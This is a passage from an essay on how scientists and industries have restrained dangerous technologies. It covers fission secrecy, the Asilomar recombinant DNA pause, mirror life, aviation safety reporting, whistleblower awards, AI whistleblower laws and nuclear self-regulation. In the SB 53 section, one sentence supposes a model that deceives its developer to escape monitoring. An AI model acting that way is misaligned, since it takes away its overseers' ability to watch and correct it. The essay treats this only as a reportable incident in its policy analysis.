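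The French refused. Joliot-Curie disliked secrecy on principle, but his group also had practical reasons. They found it hard to believe that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented pact, which seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Fermi had written to Joliot-Curie two days after Szilard's first letter without mentioning secrecy, so the French had good reason to expect him to publish. If he published first, they might struggle to raise money for work on nuclear power. An American news release had also wrongly implied that a group in Washington already had their result, so the secret seemed to be out.

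On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5. The paper prompted scientists in Germany and Britain to alert their governments, and official research programmes followed.

Szilard carried on, withholding a paper of his own in February 1940 and persuading a graduate student to withhold a finished thesis. He also told the US government's uranium committee that young physicists who had not yet made their names should get extra pay for staying silent. The committee did almost nothing. In June 1940, *Physical Review* printed a paper from Berkeley that revealed the first step towards making plutonium, and physicists as far away as Britain protested.

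Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had recently joined a division of the National Research Council, which gave him some standing with editors. He wrote to them proposing that authors submit fission papers to a committee, which would send sensitive ones only to the few people who needed them. He expected them all to appear eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within weeks the arrangement covered all American fission research, without any government official taking part.

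Breit's offer protected priority much as the cable to Paris had. But by then France was falling, and British and German scientists had stopped publishing on fission when war broke out, so an American who waited had much less to fear from rivals abroad. The editors could also stop a paper whose authors, like those at Berkeley, had not seen the danger in it.

### Did the secrecy mislead Germany?

Weart suggests that withholding one measurement might have changed the course of the war. In the spring of 1940, Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite, a form of carbon, could serve in a reactor. Columbia kept the figure secret, over Fermi's angry objections. German physicists later measured a much higher absorption and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of.

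*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) undermines this story. German graphite contained more boron, a strong absorber of neutrons, than any graphite Fermi considered. Germany also lacked coke pure enough to make better graphite, and needed what coke it had for steel. The Americans succeeded largely because they found unusually clean petroleum coke in Pennsylvania in the winter of 1941–42.

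Keeping the carbon result secret also probably made little difference. Fermi and Anderson's value for how readily carbon captures neutrons was 3.0 millibarns, and Werner Heisenberg had already estimated the same value in a 1939 report to the German army. Publication might have made the Germans distrust their own result of 7.5 and look for boron in their carbon sooner. But the physicist Wilhelm Hanle found the boron within a few months, and the army still ruled out graphite in February 1942, partly because it saw no practical way to get purer carbon.

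The campaign as a whole is harder to judge. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises a study by Katja Grace, concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation. It adds that this may not have mattered much, because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons. The physicists could not have known that in 1940, so their caution was reasonable even if it had little effect.

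### Recombinant DNA: the pause and the price of going first

Biologists faced a similar choice in the 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different species. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes what the first laboratory to try it gave up out of caution. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of Paul Berg's at Stanford, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught a summer course she attended, was alarmed and urged Berg to stop. Mertz dropped the plan, and Berg suspended the work that winter. In 1972 she found a much easier way to join DNA, but she sterilised the molecules she had made instead of putting them into bacteria.

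Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer went ahead. They applied Mertz's published method to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy, and showed in 1973 that the joined DNA multiplied inside bacteria. Another of Berg's students, John Morrow, then worked with them to copy frog genes this way. Berg learned of the frog experiment only afterwards, and was upset that his group had lost priority. Cohen and Boyer later secured the patents without including Mertz.

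A pause that applies to everyone removes this penalty. In July 1974 Berg and ten others, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria antibiotic resistance that they did not already have, and the other linked genes from animal viruses to plasmids. Berg and the biochemist Maxine Singer write in *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995) that scientists observed the moratorium universally. Both helped organise the conference that followed, so they were judging their own work, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* gives the same account. Nobody inspected laboratories, but a scientist who broke the moratorium would have struggled to claim credit for the result without admitting the breach.

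In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, with lawyers and journalists present. They decided that the research should resume under strict conditions. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* gives the two basic principles: researchers should build containment into the design of an experiment, and they should match the containment to the estimated risk as closely as possible. *CRISPR as agent* notes that the conference statement set out four levels of physical containment. The statement also recommended biological barriers, such as bacteria that cannot survive outside a laboratory, and ruled out some experiments for the time being.

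The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these recommendations into guidelines in 1976 and made them a condition of its grants. A university biologist who ignored the conference's advice had previously risked colleagues' disapproval, and could now also lose the money that paid for the laboratory.

### Who set the agenda at Asilomar

The organisers kept the discussion to technical hazards. They considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but he wanted to talk about eugenics and who controls the direction of research, and they left him out. At the opening session David Baltimore, one of the organisers, excluded military uses and the genetic engineering of humans from the discussion. Critics have since argued that scientists defined the problem so that only scientists could solve it. At a public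 hearing on the NIH guidelines in 1976, the microbiologist Roy Curtiss pointed out that people who did these experiments might seem to have a stake in how strict the rules were.

Berg and Singer reply that the agenda was deliberately narrow because the meeting was short, genetic engineering of plants, animals and people was still speculative, and the possible danger to public health was more urgent. They add that frank public discussion helped avoid restrictive national legislation, and that officials relaxed the rules as evidence accumulated. After twenty years and millions of experiments, they knew of no documented harm to public health from the technique.

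This is a good defence of leaving out designer babies, since nobody could create them in 1975, but a weaker defence of leaving out commerce. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique in November 1974, four months after both men signed the letter asking for a pause and three months before the conference. Berg knew, and worried that publicity about the patent would derail the safety talks. Robert Helling, who had worked on the experiments, asked Cohen about it at Asilomar, and by Helling's account Cohen refused to discuss it. The safety record doesn't answer Signer's complaint either, because he was asking who should decide, and a group can make a sound decision without having the right to make it alone.

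The scientists who spoke up found it uncomfortable. According to Distillations, when a television interviewer asked Berg in March 1977 whether he would do it again, he said it had been right at the time but he didn't know what he would answer now.

### The insulin race

By then the rules were restricting several laboratories that were competing to make human insulin in bacteria. The winner could expect fame, patents and a contract with a drug company. At the University of California, San Francisco, Axel Ullrich was trying to clone the rat insulin gene. In January 1977 he began using a plasmid that he believed the NIH had cleared, but the agency had not yet certified it. Yi reports that the group discovered the breach on 4 February and kept working with the clones for some weeks before destroying them.

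Rumours about the affair led the university to investigate. The group's published paper described an experiment with a different plasmid, which the group had finished only three weeks after the NIH certified that plasmid. Some people suspected that the work had not happened as described. An observer in Boyer's laboratory at the time wrote that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

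The guidelines did not apply to companies unless they took NIH money. Stanford said it would use its patent to make industrial licensees comply, but Yi finds little evidence that this controlled the race. Boyer had co-founded a company, Genentech, in 1976. Cloning the natural human insulin gene would have required a laboratory with the highest level of containment, so Genentech had chemists build an artificial one, which the guidelines did not restrict in the same way. In 1978 its bacteria made human insulin, and the drug company Eli Lilly signed a contract with it. The NIH worried mainly about unknown fragments of animal or viral DNA, and an artificial gene contained none. So although the critics saw private firms escaping the rules, in this instance the rules led a company to use a safer method.

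A more serious failure came in November 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Three years earlier, the organisers of an international summit had said such work would be irresponsible until scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed to it. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison. The penalty may deter imitators, but it came after the girls were born.

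### Mirror life: stopping before anyone succeeds

A penalty imposed afterwards would be even less useful if the experiment could not be contained. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Natural proteins are almost all left-handed, and natural DNA is almost all right-handed. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, which would be built from the opposite forms, but one might escape immune systems and natural predators, infect people, animals and plants, and spread through ecosystems.

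Until recently, many scientists found the idea of creating mirror life attractive. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* reports that some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in February 2019 to suggest daring projects for the US National Science Foundation, and that mirror bacteria became a leading candidate. A 1992 letter in *Science*, quoted by Smith (2025) in *Opening remarks*, had already warned that mirror life would be immune to attack from normal life.

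In December 2024, 38 researchers from ten countries argued in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence showed that the danger was not extraordinary. In a passage that the campaign site GMWatch quotes, they asked that research with this goal "not be permitted" and that funders refuse to support it. *Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, reports that some of them had worked on creating mirror life before deciding against it. These researchers were giving up a chance to be first, so the warning is hard to dismiss as an attempt to hold back competitors.

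Several American funders have said they will not pay for attempts to make mirror life. A month after the warning, the Congressional Research Service briefed members of Congress on the proposal in *Mirror Life* (2025), comparing the proposal with the 1974 moratorium. The Institut Pasteur in Paris and the University of Manchester hosted discussions of the risks. In October, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for stronger government action.

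Experts still disagree about the danger. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records a September 2025 workshop where speakers disagreed about whether mirror cells could survive in nature, and one thought it was too early to choose measures for reducing the risk. Some advisers to the fund that requested the workshop co-wrote the *Science* warning. Even so, much of the programme covered the benefits of mirror molecules, and the published summary includes many doubts about the threat.

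Scientists currently give up fairly little by not creating mirror cells, because most of the foreseeable benefits, such as drugs that the body breaks down slowly, come from mirror molecules and do not require a living mirror cell. Mirror ribosomes may be harder to give up. Ribosomes are the parts of a cell that make proteins, and scientists and drug companies want a mirror version because it could be useful for producing mirror proteins. One workshop participant suggested building a mirror ribosome as a possible red line because it might lead to self-replication. Another thought that large technical obstacles might remain even after someone built one.

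Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, reject both of the earlier models. They argue that secrecy like Szilard's would not work because the materials and skills are available around the world, and that it would make rivals suspicious. Governments also could not adjust the rules as they learn, as the NIH did, because containment might become impossible with the first successful experiment. They want the United States to commit publicly to not developing mirror life, even if it suspects that others are trying, and to work openly with China on shared risk assessments. They also recommend monitoring and verification. This approach seems right, though verification will be difficult while much of the same laboratory work serves harmless purposes.

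### Loke's six cases

*Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* (Loke, 2021) covers past efforts by scientists or companies to limit a dangerous technology with little government involvement. Loke spent an hour or two on each of 20 leads, scored how closely each resembled AI development, and examined six. Fission secrecy and Asilomar were the most successful. The others included attempts by biology journals to restrict risky papers and by makers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders.

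Loke identified five conditions that seemed to make such efforts more likely. Here is how they apply to the two successes, with mirror life added for comparison:

| Condition | Fission, 1940 | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Mirror life, 2024–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible risk | War in Europe | Worrying experiments | Predictions only |
| Threat of regulation | Apparently none | A large motive | Proposals for it |
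| Small field | Yes | Yes | Yes, for now |
| Gatekeepers | Journals and Breit's committee | Journals, then the NIH | Several funders |
| Support from credentialed scientists | Fermi, reluctantly | Berg, Baltimore and others | The 38 authors |

Six cases cannot show which of these conditions matter. Five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and the two successes had nearly all of them. Several of the cases also come from biotechnology. Loke chose cases in which somebody had made an effort, so there is no comparison with dangerous technologies where nobody tried. Loke acknowledges most of these limits and calls the ratings uncertain and highly subjective.

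The two attempts at fission secrecy are more informative, because the field and many of the people stayed the same. The 1939 campaign had Szilard, a small field and a sensible way to protect priority, but it failed. The 1940 attempt succeeded, when the war had made the danger plain, editors were enforcing the plan and foreign competitors had stopped publishing. This supports Loke's conditions of visible risk and gatekeepers, and suggests a sixth, that scientists must not expect a rival to publish first. The threat of regulation looks less essential, since the physicists succeeded without it.

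At Asilomar, the field was small, journals cooperated and famous scientists gave their support, all before much commercial money arrived. Companies then drew researchers into work not subject to the conditions of NIH grants, and the danger seemed less real as experiments continued without accidents. Loke thought the wider AI community might be too large for this kind of restraint, but that the few groups trying to build the most advanced systems might be small enough. Those groups already had large commercial interests when people began calling for a pause in AI development.

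Commercial interests can be compatible with restraint, as the synthetic DNA industry shows. Four companies held about 80 percent of the market, and some of their biggest customers, large drug companies, pressed them to check who was ordering DNA and what the DNA could do. A manufacturer that refused risked losing those customers, so manufacturers had a commercial reason to screen orders.

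## Air safety reports and whistleblower awards: making it worthwhile to disclose danger

The drug companies knew which checks to ask DNA manufacturers for, but often only the people doing the work can see a danger, and they usually lose by speaking up. A pilot who admits a mistake may have her licence suspended, and an employee who exposes his employer may lose his job. The United States offers immunity to people in aviation who report their own mistakes and, under its anti-fraud law, payment to people who report someone else's wrongdoing.

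### A near miss that only one airline heard about

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control as they approached Dulles airport, near Washington. They descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A few weeks before, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood an identical clearance and narrowly missed the same mountaintop (Jackman, 2016, *NASA's ASRS Marking 40 Years*). According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), United told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

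In the official accident report, quoted in US Deadly Events' *1974 — Dec 1, TWA Flight 514 Flies into Mt. Weather, VA*, investigators regretted that the earlier incident had not been subject to "uninhibited reporting". They also noted that TWA and the US Air Force had both told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, that pilots could misinterpret the words "cleared for the approach". The FAA therefore already knew that the wording was ambiguous, but it had no report that the wording had nearly caused a crash.

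The FAA set up a safety reporting programme in 1975, but it also punished pilots who broke the rules. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* quotes the FAA's admission that this role would discourage people from trusting the programme. The FAA therefore paid NASA, which has no power over pilots, to collect the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System started in April 1976.

### From the cockpit to an alert

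A pilot who mistakenly strays from her assigned altitude has ten days to report it to NASA if she wants immunity. Her name and contact details go on a strip at the top of the form. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts from a staff of experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics screen the report within five working days, and one may call her to clarify something. They then remove everything that could identify her, return the strip with a date stamp and destroy the original report.

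If the report describes a hazard, NASA sends an anonymous alert to whoever can fix it. After an alert in 2023 about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles, the airport said it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge. Many reports also go into a public database.

The pilot needs proof that she reported, and returning the strip cleverly makes her the only one who holds it. If NASA kept a list of everyone who had admitted a mistake, the FAA would be tempted to use it. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) states that NASA has never breached confidentiality.

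The same document limits the immunity. The FAA cannot use the report against her, but it can act on what it learns elsewhere, for example from radar. It may still rule that she broke a regulation, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of competence. She must also have had no violation in the previous five years. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still on them.

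Pilots cannot always tell in advance whether they qualify for the waiver. Shackelford, a law firm, describes a case in which the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which hears pilots' appeals, agreed that a pilot's conduct was not deliberate but ruled that it was not inadvertent either, so he lost the waiver.

Waiving the penalty gives a selfish pilot a reason to report her mistake. If a suspension would cost her $10,000 and the FAA has a 20 percent chance of discovering the mistake, spending half an hour on the report saves her an expected $2,000. If she is certain that nobody noticed, the waiver is worth nothing to her, and reporting depends on her goodwill. NASA therefore probably receives more reports of mistakes that someone else might have seen than of mistakes only the pilot knows about.

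### Why the number of reports does not measure risk

NASA received about 400 air safety reports a month in the early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. It now usually receives more than 10,000 a month. It has received more than 2.3 million in total and issued more than 8,150 alerts, roughly one for every 280 reports.

The number of reports depends on both how many incidents occur and what share of them people report, so the 25-fold rise in reports since 1976 does not mean that flying has become 25 times more dangerous. If incidents fall from 1,000 to 500 while the share reported rises from 20 to 50 percent, reports rise from 200 to 250. Reports fell by 39 percent in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic, but that does not mean each remaining flight was safer. Several people may also report the same event, and NASA warns in *ASRS Database Online* that it does not verify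 what they write.

AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect 'Healthy Safety Culture'* reports that NASA welcomed the 2023 surge in reports as a sign that people were willing to speak up. When reports to a separate programme fell, AIN (2025) relayed its organisers' warning that employees might have stopped taking part. Both interpretations are plausible, but the counts cannot confirm either. Individual reports are more useful than the counts because a single one can reveal a hazard that nobody else knew about.

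### Airlines and their regulator share data

Fixing many hazards requires changes at every airline. *A Stellar CAST* (Matthews, 2007) recounts that in February 1997 a White House commission set a goal of cutting the rate of fatal accidents by 80 percent within ten years. The FAA and the industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team that year. Its members study pooled data, including voluntary reports, and agree on improvements that airlines adopt voluntarily. But FAA inspectors check whether each airline has considered the risks the team identified, and they may watch an airline more closely if it has not.

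The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) describes how voluntary reports revealed a problem with the devices that warn pilots about high ground. The devices had nearly eliminated one kind of crash, but pilots were learning to ignore them because of false alarms. Analysts worked out what was setting off the false alarms, the team agreed on two changes, and pilots then reported fewer of them.

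The risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008. The FAA credits new aircraft and regulations as well as the team, so the team's contribution is hard to isolate. FLYING's *Have FAA/Industry Safety Efforts Worked?* adds that a similar committee for private flying did not significantly reduce fatal accidents. This may be because a few dozen airlines can retrain all their pilots, whereas private pilots mostly answer only to themselves.

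### The collision that the data predicted

On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) calls it the country's deadliest air accident since 2001. A helicopter path called Route 4 ran beneath the approach to one of the runways. Even a helicopter at the maximum permitted height of 200 feet could pass within 75 feet of a landing plane, and this one was flying above that limit.

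Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, and FlightGlobal give the evidence that investigators found afterwards:

| Source | Period | What it contained |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and planes |
| Aircraft position data | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 encounters within one nautical mile and 400 feet of height, 85 of them within about 1,500 feet and 200 feet of height |
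| Automatic risk reports | June 2022 to May 2025 | 874 reports, none of which the FAA classed as a near mid-air collision |
| Army brigade pilots' hazard reports | The year before the crash | None |

Most of the 15,214 encounters were probably harmless, and a pattern is easier to see after a crash. But the FAA had not used some of this data to look for danger. Its staff reviewed the 874 automatic reports mainly for rule violations, and a helicopter and a plane could pass dangerously close without either pilot breaking a rule.

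After a near miss in 2013, controllers in the airport's tower formed a group that proposed moving or closing the stretch of Route 4 beside the airport. The group raised the idea again in later years, and members recalled getting no explanation of why their superiors had not acted. When they asked the FAA to mark the danger areas as "hotspots" on helicopter pilots' charts, the agency refused because hotspots were for aircraft on the ground. The FAA removed that stretch of Route 4 from its charts six weeks after the crash.

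Fear accounts for some of the failure. Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, reports that some FAA staff feared retaliation, and one safety specialist would not talk to investigators until she had retired. But controllers at the tower were comfortable using their confidential reporting programme, which received 520 reports about the airport between 2011 and 2023. Immunity had persuaded people to report problems without obliging anyone to respond. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's failure to review its data and act on recommendations as part of the probable cause.

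A right to a reply might have helped the controllers. Federal law requires the Department of Transportation to answer each NTSB recommendation in writing within 90 days, but the controllers' group had no right to a reply. A duty to reply is not enough, however, because the NTSB found that the FAA's failure to carry out some of the NTSB's earlier recommendations had contributed to the accident. The NTSB now wants a public database of close encounters, which would let outsiders notice a pattern that the FAA was neglecting. The FAA (2026) has announced a new safety oversight office and a single system for managing risk across the agency.

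### Paying people to expose fraud

Immunity does little for a clerk who discovers that her hospital is billing the government for treatment it never gave, because she has done nothing wrong. The False Claims Act, a Civil War law that Congress strengthened in 1986, lets her sue the hospital on the government's behalf. A defendant that loses owes three times the government's loss, plus penalties, and the whistleblower typically receives 15 to 30 percent of what the government recovers. If the hospital overcharged by $10 million and pays $30 million, a 20 percent share is $6 million.

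According to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*, whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 such suits that year. These and earlier whistleblower suits accounted for more than $5.3 billion of the year's $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments, and the total since 1986 exceeds $85 billion. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* notes that the government has not yet collected all of this money. The 2025 figure includes a $1.6 billion verdict that was under appeal.

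The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices fraud against investors, has run a similar programme since 2010, but its whistleblowers do not have to sue. If their information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC pays them 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects. Payments fell from $600 million in fiscal 2023 to $255 million in 2024 and $60 million in 2025, according to Whistleblower Network News. *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* (Whistleblower Network News) reports that the commission then rejected 24 claims in a row. *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) reports that awards for the full year were nevertheless more than double those of 2025.

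An employee deciding whether to speak has to weigh her likely losses against an uncertain award. If exposing the company will cost her $1 million in future earnings, a possible award of $4 million makes up for it only if she has at least a 25 percent chance of getting it. That chance depends partly on how actively the agency enforces the law, so an equally good tip is worth less when the agency brings fewer cases. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports that SEC enforcement actions fell to 348 in fiscal 2026, with about $1.1 billion in monetary relief.

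### Who exposed corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales looked for evidence that awards encourage whistleblowing by studying 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the frauds that the companies did not reveal themselves, employees exposed 17 percent, auditors 10 percent and the SEC 7 percent.

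Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care but only 14 percent in other industries. The government pays for much of American health care, so employees there could often seek an award by suing under the False Claims Act, while most employees elsewhere had no prospect of an award at the time. Health care also differs from other industries in other ways, but the gap is large and in the direction one would expect if awards encourage employees to report fraud.

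Employees also had good reasons to stay silent. Of the employee whistleblowers whose names became known, 82 percent said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly.

### Do awards encourage bad reports?

Critics worry that awards encourage false accusations. Whistleblowers get nothing unless the case succeeds, so an invented claim is unlikely to pay, and Dyck and his co-authors found no sign that the stronger incentives in health care had produced more frivolous suits. But weak tips take little effort to send, and regulators have to spend a lot of time reading them. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in fiscal 2024, and two people sent more than 14,000 of them.

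Awards can also tempt people to wait while a fraud grows. If the hospital overcharges by $10 million every year, the clerk's 20 percent share grows from $6 million after one year to $12 million after two. The law counters this by rewarding only the first person to file, so waiting another year pays only if she thinks a colleague is less than 50 percent likely to file before her. The SEC can also reduce an award for unreasonable delay. These rules work less well when only one person knows, and delay in a safety case could lead to deaths, not just financial losses.

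A third worry is that employees will go straight to the government instead of letting their company fix the problem. British financial regulators raised this in 2014 when they advised Parliament against awards. The SEC tries to prevent it by letting employees report internally first. If they then contact the SEC within 120 days, it treats their report as if they had made it on the date they reported internally. In its 2020 report, the SEC said that about 81 percent of the insiders who had won awards had first raised their concerns internally or knew that the company was aware of them. That figure covers only winners, but it suggests that awards have not made internal reporting pointless.

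Payment could also weaken people's moral motivation to report, as it may weaken some donors' motivation to give blood. Jeffrey Butler, Danila Serra and Giancarlo Spagnolo tested this in a laboratory experiment, *Motivating Whistleblowers* (2020). Rewards made participants more likely to report a manager's wrongdoing, without much weakening their concern for what others would think of them. Participants were more likely to report if they expected to be judged by people who knew about the harm, and less likely if those people did not know. An AI researcher who warns of a danger few people have heard of may therefore expect little admiration.

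### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that employees leaving OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed a promise never to criticise it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, told The New York Times that he stood to lose about $1.7 million. After the reports, OpenAI apologised, said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and released former employees from the promise.

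In June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to drop such agreements, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and independent experts, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because they focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks the signatories feared were not yet regulated.

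### What the new AI laws offer

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier AI companies whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It protects them when they warn the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a violation of the law. It also covers warnings about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no rule. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers illegal conduct.

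SB 53 also requires the companies to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the definition leaves out many near misses. The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, counts only if it leads to death or injury. Such a requirement would have excluded the United crew's escape in 1974. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count without injuring anyone, but only if the deception shows that catastrophic risk is materially higher. The office is due to publish anonymous summaries once a year from 2027, which is slow compared with NASA's alerts.

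In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for an initial report, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has also covered people who report breaches of the AI Act, including contractors and former employees. The directive frees whistleblowers from liability for breaking a confidentiality agreement if they reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary. It does not cover reports of a danger that involves no breach of the rules, but the AI Act requires these developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, so an employee can often describe a neglected danger as a breach.

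US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. It would protect employees and contractors who report a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, even if the company had not broken a law. It would also stop companies from making staff sign these rights away. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

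The arrangements offer the person who speaks up very different things:

| | Immunity | Protection from retaliation | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | No fine or suspension for most inadvertent violations | Anonymity only | None |
| False Claims Act | None | Reinstatement and double back pay | Usually 15–30% of the recovery |
| SEC programme | None | Reinstatement and double back pay | 10–30% of the money collected |
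| SB 53 | None | Right to sue; anonymous internal channel | None |
| EU rules | No liability for justified breaches of confidentiality | Ban on retaliation | None |
| Federal AI bill | None | Reinstatement and double back pay | None |

### When the danger is legal

Immunity and payment both depend on the law penalizing what is disclosed. The FAA can reward a pilot's honesty by waiving a suspension only because it has the power to suspend her, and the SEC pays whistleblowers out of money it takes from wrongdoers. An AI company that releases a dangerous model without breaking any law owes no fine, so a regulator has no penalty to waive or money to share. Protecting whistleblowers from retaliation doesn't require a penalty for the danger they report, which may be why lawmakers have relied on it for AI.

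Written commitments can narrow the gap. Under SB 53, a large developer that publishes a safety plan and then ignores it breaks the law, even if the plan promised more than the law required. An employee who reports this is therefore reporting a violation. But the rule also gives companies a reason to promise little. The penalty is also capped at $1 million per violation, so even a 30 percent share would be $300,000, much less than Kokotajlo stood to lose.

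A government could instead pay fixed awards out of public funds for warnings about dangers that break no law. Someone would then have to decide which warnings deserved an award without a court's verdict, and often before any harm had occurred. A panel of independent experts could base its decision on something easier to check, such as whether the employee had disclosed a test result that the company had concealed.

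AI companies could also share reports of near misses, as airlines do. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draw on aviation and nuclear power to argue that AI industry bodies can contribute meaningfully to safety. A neutral organisation could collect the reports and remove the names, but there are so few frontier AI companies that rivals might easily guess which one had written a report. The organisation would also need someone with the authority to act on the reports, which the controllers in Washington never had.

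## Nuclear power and chemicals: two industries that tried to regulate themselves

Like airlines before 1976, American nuclear operators had no reliable way to warn one another. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and misleading instruments led the operators to cut back the emergency cooling water. They worked out the problem in time, but nobody alerted the crews of similar reactors. When the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, the crew made the same mistake and about half the reactor core melted. Little radiation escaped, but every nuclear company in the country faced new rules and a frightened public.

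The chemical industry's disaster came in December 1984, when a pesticide plant run by Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary leaked poisonous gas over the city of Bhopal and killed thousands of people. Both industries responded by regulating themselves. The nuclear companies set up an inspectorate, while the chemical companies wrote a code and assessed their own progress in following it.

### Why competitors would watch one another

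Because an accident at one company could hurt the others, companies in both industries had a selfish reason to care about their competitors' safety. Suppose an industry has 27 companies, and one of them saves $3 million a year by neglecting maintenance. This raises its yearly chance of a serious accident by 1 in 1,000. An accident would cost it $1 billion and cost each of the other 26 companies $500 million in lost business and stricter regulation. The careless company expects to lose $1 million a year and save $3 million, so it carries on. The others expect to lose $0.5 million a year each, or $13 million in total.

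If watching the careless company costs 2 a year, no other company will do it alone, because each would save only 0.5. Together they gain 11 by paying someone to do it. But they gain only from preventing accidents that damage them, and pollution that makes people ill costs them nothing if no one traces it to the industry.

### How the nuclear institute works

The nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, and every company that runs an American nuclear power plant has belonged to it since. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) puts the institute's budget that year at $81.6 million, mostly from members' dues, and its staff at about 360. Members also lent it more than 600 people for short assignments in 2006, many of them to inspect other companies' plants.

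An INPO team visits each plant about every two years. The inspectors watch people at work and compare what they see with standards that INPO and the industry wrote together, which often go beyond the law. They then present their findings to the company's chief executive in person, and INPO grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard study of INPO, describes an annual meeting at which INPO's president showed the chief executives every plant's latest grade. A chief executive whose plant had a 5 therefore had to face peers who could see that he was endangering their business.

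If embarrassment does not work, INPO's head can go to the company's board of directors, and INPO can suspend the company's membership. INPO had never suspended a member by 2007, but suspension would make insurance harder to get. The utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, can read INPO's reports on the plants it covers. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, plants' grades also influence what they pay for insurance. The article also says that INPO, in its first 15 years, persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay opening them until they had fixed particular problems.

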